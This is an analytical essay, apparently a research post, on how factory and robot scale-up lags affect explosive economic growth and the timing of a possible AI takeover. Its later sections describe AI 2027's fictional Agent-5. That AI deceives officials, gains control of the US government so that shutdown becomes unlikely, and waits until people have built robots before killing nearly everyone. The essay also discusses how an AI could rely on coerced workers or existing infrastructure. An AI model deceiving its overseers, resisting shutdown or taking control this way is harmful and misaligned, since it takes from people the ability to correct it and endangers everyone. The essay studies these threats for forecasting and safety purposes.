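An economy in which capital doubles every few months has an unusually young stock of factories. At a growth rate of 0.59, about 45% of all capacity is less than a year old. If each new factory produced only half its planned output in its first year because of ramp-up, the economy would lose about 22% of its potential output. The loss would be 36% at a growth rate of 1.28, and less than 2% in an economy growing at 3% a year. The input-output tables mostly describe factories that finished ramping up long ago, so the model needs longer lags to account for ramp-up. Superhuman engineering could reduce the loss by copying proven factories exactly.

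*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) distinguishes growth from building more machines from growth from building better ones. In its simplest model, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, much like k in the lag equation. Output grows exponentially if A stays fixed, but growth speeds up if A rises, so robots might double in number in the first year and triple in the second. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would sharply raise growth even without automated research, whereas automating research alone might not.

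The first doublings can therefore use existing designs, so a delay in bringing new designs into production hardly affects them, but it slows the later acceleration. On Forethought's estimates, if robots get cheaper at the rate that fits the whole economy, the cost of making them halves after three doublings of output, and growth then becomes twice as fast. The table assumes that growth speeds up in steps, starting from a doubling time of one year.

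| Time for an improvement to reach mass production | First three doublings, years | Next nine doublings, years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 6 months | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 2 years | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Twelve doublings would make the economy about 4,000 times as large, so it might run into resource limits before completing them. But a two-year scale-up makes the later period nearly twice as long without changing the first three years. If superhuman engineering cut that scale-up to six months, it would save 1.6 years.

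Solar power is a good example of a new design that could matter later. In the fourth part of the series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that with current technology, energy production limits growth more tightly than any other sector. In an economy that ran on today's solar panels, the power industry would need about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself. He also sketches a solar grid made of very thin panels that last only a year. Even with the factories and their lags included, this grid could double in ten days to a month. But the panels would use perovskite tandem cells, which nobody yet makes at scale. The design would still have to go through pilot lines, qualification and ramp-up, and the economy would keep growing at the slower rate until it did.

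### Could one bottleneck hold back the rest?

A single scarce input can limit the growth of everything that needs it. In the discussion under *AI Industrial Takeoff*, another posting of Binder's first article, a reader suggests that advanced chips could be that input, perhaps after the fourth doubling rather than the first. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the capital a growing economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. He admits he has not studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector.

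His reply works for an economy that has already adjusted but is less convincing for the years before that. ASML's expansion plans would let the world's stock of EUV machines grow by roughly 23% a year. At that rate, the stock would be 2.8 times as large after five years, while an economy doubling every 14 months would be 19 times as large. Each machine would then have to support about seven times as much output. Better chip designs and more efficient AI could close some of this gap, and robots could use chips diverted from other uses. Superhuman engineering could also help ASML and its suppliers expand faster, but they would have to start early.

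The growth rate also depends on how much computing a robot needs. Binder takes his central figure from an estimate whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he assumes, the growth rate under emergency operation falls from 0.79 to 0.46, a doubling time of 18 months. He accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could greatly slow growth, but expects they would soon fall.

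A six-month average lag could include a few parts that take three years, and those parts could delay everything else unless firms can replace or stockpile them. *Echoes and Delays* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2025) studies how construction and delivery times spread economic shocks through supply chains, and finds that the effects vary widely between sectors.

Raw materials seem less likely to stop the first few doublings. Mining is about 1% of output in the fast-growing economy, according to Binder, so even a large rise in mining costs would do little harm. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Switching entirely to solar power with batteries, or to nuclear power, would give doubling times of about 17 to 18 months at the costs projected for 2030, before accounting for lags and consumption.

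In the long run, a fixed resource could matter more. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and other natural resources receive a constant share of income. If that share is 5% and everything else can accumulate, output eventually grows 20 times as fast as technology improves. If technology improved at 1% a year, output would grow at about 20% a year and double every three and a half years. This is much faster than growth today but much slower than Binder's rates. Trammell and Korinek don't expect a hard resource limit to constrain growth soon, because people use less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the earth's surface.

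### Tasks that stay with humans

AI and robots may be unable to do some tasks for a long time. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their machines had kept improving as they did, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Better machines would have done little for the economy because the tasks that weren't automated would have limited output.

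Binder replies that workers freed by automation could do the remaining tasks. If humans still had to do one task in 20, everyone else could move into that work, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. At one doubling every 14 months, that growth would take about five years, and he expects AI to learn most of the remaining tasks in that time.

The 20-fold figure assumes that people can change jobs easily. They probably can if the remaining task is cleaning a building, but if it is repairing lithography machines, a few thousand specialists would have to train everyone else, as when TSMC sent its new American engineers to train in Taiwan for a year or more. If the specialists can double their number every two years, and the task can't be automated or worked around, production that depends on them can double only every two years. AI could speed up the training, but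 growth would still be much slower than in Binder's case.

Human services are less of a problem for Binder's argument because he measures physical output. As goods get cheaper, childcare and live music would become relatively expensive and might come to dominate GDP, but a shortage of people to provide them would not stop steel production. Trammell and Korinek similarly note that capital could grow rapidly even while the production of consumer goods still depended on scarce human labour.

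A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff* asks who would buy an industrial explosion's output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Other readers answer that arms races could absorb almost any amount, or that factories run for their own growth wouldn't need consumers. Ordinary demand may be enough for the first few doublings, because Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings.

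### Slow adoption and the odds of an explosion

Firms may take years to adopt technology that works, and governments may forbid it. Binder argues that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion, because the few firms that did invest would soon outgrow the rest. In a simple version of his transition model, investing 13% of GDP in automated production doubles the economy in about five years. Investing only 0.1% still doubles it in about 12 years.

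He calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when AI will be able to do all cognitive work. That is fair when estimating the decade in which an industrial explosion might happen, but less helpful when estimating how long humans would still control most physical production after such AI appears, because a few years could be most of that time.

Binder argues that a ban on automated factories would have to hold in every country, and that any country that allowed them would soon be far richer than its neighbours. If its economy doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much. The argument seems strong for steel and simple robots, which many countries can make, but it is weaker for advanced chips, which depend on ASML's machines. A few governments could slow everyone else by restricting exports, at least until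 other countries developed substitutes.

Vasco Grilo, who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder answers that competition makes restraint unstable, and that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation will not happen. Both can be right, because the input-output tables show how fast an automated economy could grow if its owners tried, but contain no evidence on when robots will be able to do all the work or whether voters would accept the change.

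The tables may also mislead about an economy so different from the one they describe. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about AI and explosive growth, one side doubts that economists' models can be extended so far beyond historical experience, because simplifications that are harmless today may stop being so. Tamay Besiroglu, on the other side, answers that growth also sped up greatly after the Industrial Revolution. But that acceleration took generations, so it gives little evidence about whether thousands of supply chains could all expand twentyfold in five years.

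## What do scale-up lags imply for AI takeover timelines?

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain so much control over the world that people can no longer take it back. Some takeover forecasts end with human extinction. But AI systems need chips and electricity that people still produce, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running. The years it takes to scale up robots and factories could therefore delay the point at which an AI could keep running without people.

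### The argument from dependence

The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems need electricity, repairs and eventually new chips.
2. People now do much of the work in the power stations, mines and fabs that supply these.
3. Replacing those people would take capable robots in large numbers, and factories to make and repair them.
4. Scaling up the robots and factories takes years, and until then an AI that wants to keep running can't dispense with people.

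In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect that, all else equal, a faster industrial explosion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure.

The argument does not cover every kind of AI or takeover. An AI that didn't care about its own future, or wrongly believed it could manage without people, might kill them before it could replace them. An AI could also gain control of a government while people kept running the power stations.

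### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra calls AI that has passed the fourth step "self-sufficient AI". In her debate with Timothy B. Lee, she defines it as AI systems with enough factories, mines, fabs and robots that they need no human labour, physical or mental, to keep increasing their own population (Cotra and Lee). If a plague killed all humans, such systems could keep their power stations running and expand by mining quartz, refining it into silicon and making new chips.

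Cotra thinks AI would probably have to be self-sufficient to drive humanity fully extinct. She also thinks self-sufficiency would come late, and that weaker milestones may matter more for policy. One of these concerns the number of people AI systems still need. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how that number changes.

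She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening. His median estimate is 50 years.

### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra and Lee disagree about why few of today's humanoid robots do useful work. Cotra thinks the main reason is poor control, which better AI would fix. If so, the robots that factories are already making could quickly become useful. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands.

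Lee also worries about energy use, reliability and repair costs. A prototype may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Without repairs, factories making 12 million robots a year would keep only about 230,000 working at any time if each robot lasted a week, but 60 million if each lasted five years. Repairs would help, but they would use up parts and robot labour.

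His doubts come partly from reporting on simpler robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, were delivering lunch. He wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough. He suspects that maintenance, reliability work and thin profit margins slowed their spread.

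Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. This forecast is less pessimistic than it sounds. The table starts from the 16,000 humanoids that Denain and Rivière estimate factories made in 2025, and shows how long it would take to make each total at a constant doubling time. It doesn't account for robots wearing out.

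| Doubling time of yearly output | Years to make 100 million | Years to make 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.5 | 8 |
| 12 months | 12 | 15 |
| 18 months | 17 | 22 |

Lee's range corresponds to output doubling every 10 to 16 months, close to the estimates from most models of an industrial explosion. Humanoid robot output has recently been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base.

Most of the gap between the two forecasts comes from the time before mass production. If Lee's median is 50 years and mass production takes 10 to 20 of them, he expects a good enough prototype to take roughly 30 to 40 years. Halving the time for mass production would bring his median forward by only five to ten years.

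Those 30 to 40 years seem too long if superhuman engineering arrives soon. According to Cotra, Lee has written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. Such AI could work on the hands and joints, and a firm could find weak parts sooner by running test robots day and night. Lee would probably reply that the human body may depend on a different kind of technology. Aircraft outperform birds in many ways, but nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch and has a bird's energy efficiency. Similarly, nobody knows how to make a steel hand that heals after a cut, as fingers do.

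Cotra thinks highly intelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability, which is one reason her forecast is shorter. Lee thinks that smart enough AI would probably work something out eventually, but that a new technology of this kind could take decades. Neither view has much evidence behind it, since what we know about scale-up comes from ordinary machines.

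Cotra and Lee agree more about what to watch. Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or cost. Lee would change his mind if the number of humanoid robots rose quickly, even if their hands were poor, because people could give machines bigger knobs. He expects firms to prefer specialised robots that do 95–99% of a job and leave the rest to a person. If so, automation could advance for years without making AI self-sufficient.

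### Robot production in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, describes a much faster build-up. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops a superhuman AI called Agent-5 in late 2027. In 2028, the United States and China create special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive most rules. Displaced workers move there for high pay, and Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building the factories. The build-up starts with superhuman engineering but without capable robots, which come later, and most of the new capacity is used to build more.

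In AI 2027, special economic zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Their economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the ordinary economy makes it double faster. In notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland say its factories convert to new products about five times as fast as factories did in the Second World War. They call this a reasonable guess for what a million superintelligences could achieve, but say they are very uncertain.

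Ford's Willow Run plant took three years from ground-breaking to reach its target of one bomber an hour. A fivefold speed-up would cut that to about seven months, roughly the time the zones have in 2028. But Ford was building an aircraft that had already flown, while Agent-5's robots and factories are new designs, generations ahead of existing ones. They would need pilot lines and tests first, and the scenario includes no separate time for these.

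The paper's other comparison is a car factory that makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Its estimate of the factory's weight, about 590,000 tons, comes from scaling up the weight of the Empire State Building to the floor area of Tesla's Shanghai plant. The plant makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it would produce its own weight in about five months. However, most of the cars' weight arrives at the plant as steel, batteries and finished parts. A fair comparison would include the steelworks, battery factories and mines. It would also account for how much harder it is to make a ton of precision machine tools than a ton of car.

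### Is that pace plausible?

A million robots a month is 12 million a year. If all of them were humanoids, output would have to grow 750-fold between 2025 and 2028, doubling about every four months. Denain and Rivière's more ambitious estimate is 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, two years later. Making 12 million humanoids a year, with six planetary gearboxes each, would also require about 24 times as many precise gearboxes as the world now makes.

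The comparison is not quite fair, because Denain and Rivière assume human managers and the scenario includes many kinds of robot. If robotic arms and four-legged robots count, the world made about 670,000 robots in 2025, and 12 million would be only 18 times as many. Counting them makes the 12 million figure easier to believe but less informative, since a million fixed arms a month would not replace miners or electricians.

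Energy is harder to scale up. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, energy's first doubling takes more than two years after full automation, and more likely about four. In *AI 2027*, robots and factories fill the first zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, less than two years after the zones open. Binder's model uses existing technology, so better designs could make the first doubling faster than it estimates.

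AI systems may not need growth that fast to be self-sufficient, though. A small economy could sustain them as long as it included every essential industry. If people disappeared, the power stations that had served them could run robots and data centres instead. Binder's limit is therefore stronger evidence against oceans full of factories by 2030 than against self-sufficient AI by then. A missing industry, such as lithography mirror manufacturing, would be a more serious obstacle than low total output.

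Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, notes that sceptics expect two kinds of bottleneck. A shortage of computing power could slow AI progress, while factory build times and regulation could slow AI's effect on the economy. The evidence on scale-up mainly concerns the economic bottlenecks. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's systems become superhuman in existing data centres before the first robot zone opens, so slow factories would not have prevented that step.

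### What the authors have changed

Kokotajlo and Lifland write in their notes that *AI 2027* was close to their most likely single course of events, but that their median dates for human-level AI were somewhat later than the scenario's.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030, about two years later than in *AI 2027*.

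The industrial assumptions have changed much less. According to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, the economy in *AI 2040* still roughly doubles every year, and for much of the 2030s it does so with AI no smarter than the best humans. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes double-digit and even triple-digit yearly GDP growth. GDP includes software and services, so triple-digit growth would not necessarily mean twice as many factories. But *AI 2040* evidently still assumes that physical production will expand very quickly once AI can direct it, and the main change is to the starting date.

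### Gaining power before self-sufficiency

In *AI 2027*, people lose control long before the AI could survive without them.

| Event in *AI 2027* | Date | Depends on new robot factories? |
|---|---|---|
| People's last plausible chance to keep control | December 2027 | No |
| A million robots made per month | End of 2028 | Yes |
| AI could overpower humanity by force | By late 2029 | Yes |
| AI kills nearly everyone | Mid-2030 | Yes |

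A summary of AI 2027 gives the same order. The AI first gains enough influence over the US government that a shutdown becomes very unlikely, and it turns on people only after they have built the robots.

If the build-up took six years from mid-2028 instead of two, extinction would move from mid-2030 to mid-2034, but the loss of control would still happen in December 2027. A forecaster who used factory lead times to date an AI takeover would then be right about the extinction but more than six years late about the loss of control.

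In AI 2027, Agent-5 gains control through existing institutions by giving officials good advice, earning their trust and receiving more responsibility. AI 2027 says this would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems doubtful, since ordinary lobbyists compete with one another and rarely run the monitoring systems that are supposed to check them. But a more persuasive AI would not need a factory either, so the objection concerns political judgement and has little to do with scale-up.

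AI that directs human workers, the first of Forethought's three stages, also avoids much of the delay. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. In *AI 2027*, though, the workers think they have well-paid jobs in a national industrial programme and don't know they are helping an AI take over.

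The need for workers therefore restrains an AI only if the workers understand what is happening and can act together. The number of workers also matters. Cotra suggests that robots might do nearly everything while a few thousand people handle the remaining tasks. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the tasks are scattered and a mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody in Chile. If 1% of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers were still needed, that would be 35 million people, although an economy that served only AI could drop farming, clothing and much else.

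The number of people AI needs matters because tens of millions are hard to deceive or coerce for long. Cotra points out that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced people could be enough. That point would come before full self-sufficiency, so extinction, too, may become a danger before the date forecast for self-sufficient AI.

An AI could also run for a while on infrastructure that people had already built. Cotra's definition requires AI systems to be able to expand, but they would not have to make new chips immediately. At an invented failure rate of 10% a year, half of the world's AI chips would still work after about six and a half years, and a tenth after about 22, though old chips may fail faster. An AI that needed only a tenth of them would have a long time to learn how to restart a fab. Electricity is more urgent, because grids and power stations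 need frequent attention. So the first delay that matters may be the time needed to automate maintenance, which could be much shorter than the time needed to build a new chip industry.

### What a slow build-up still buys

Slow scale-up gives people more time to take back any political influence an AI has gained. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Agent-5 avoids an open coup because people are still ahead in physical capabilities and could permanently stop it. It waits until success is nearly certain, and a longer wait means it has to keep deceiving people for longer.

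If people had a 10% chance each year of discovering the deception and shutting the AI down, they would have a 19% chance of doing so within two years and a 47% chance within six. The annual chance might fall over time, as officials came to depend on the AI and its critics lost credibility. In the scenario, each week without incident makes people trust it more. A delay helps most if governments use it to check what the AI is doing and to retain people who could run the essential industries without it.

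### Could one state outgrow its rivals?

Forethought's note also warns that a fast industrial explosion could give the leading nation a decisive economic and military advantage. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they start at the same size, the American economy is about nine times as large after ten years, since (2.5/2)^10 is 9.3.

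That result requires a large difference in growth rates that lasts a decade. A head start alone has a much smaller effect. In *AI 2027*, the leading Chinese company is two to three months behind OpenBrain. If both economies doubled once a year, a three-month head start would make the leader's economy only 19% larger than its rival's. If they doubled every month, the leader's economy would be eight times as large. A short lead in AI would therefore be unlikely to produce a decisive lead in output in the first years of an industrial explosion, when growth would be slowest.

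The country with the best AI might not build fastest. Suppose American firms had superhuman engineering six months before Chinese firms, and robot factories still took six to nine months to build in China and two years in the United States. If American firms started building immediately, their first factories would open after 24 months, while the first Chinese factories would open 12 to 15 months after the American firms started. AI could narrow the gap in construction times, but much of that gap comes from permits and working hours. Each country would also depend on imported machines and materials, at least at first.

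Military advantage may not closely follow industrial output. A nuclear-armed state can deter a much larger economy unless its rival develops weapons that undermine the deterrent, and a small number of such weapons might matter more than a ninefold lead in steel production. Large factories are also hard to hide, so a rival would have warning of the build-up. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if China expected to get superintelligence three months after the United States, it might consider attacking American data centres, or the two countries might make a deal. A slow scale-up would leave more time for an attack or a deal.

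Competition between states can also speed up the construction an AI would need. In *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AI systems each warn their own government about the other side's weapons, and both governments respond by waiving rules and building robots. A government that slowed down alone would risk falling behind. *AI 2040* tries to remove that risk by having both countries raise the permitted level of AI at the same rate and confine AI-assisted growth to zones that all parties can inspect. Inspectors could count factories and robots more easily than judge what an AI system intends, but the zones would still give AI the industrial base it now lacks.
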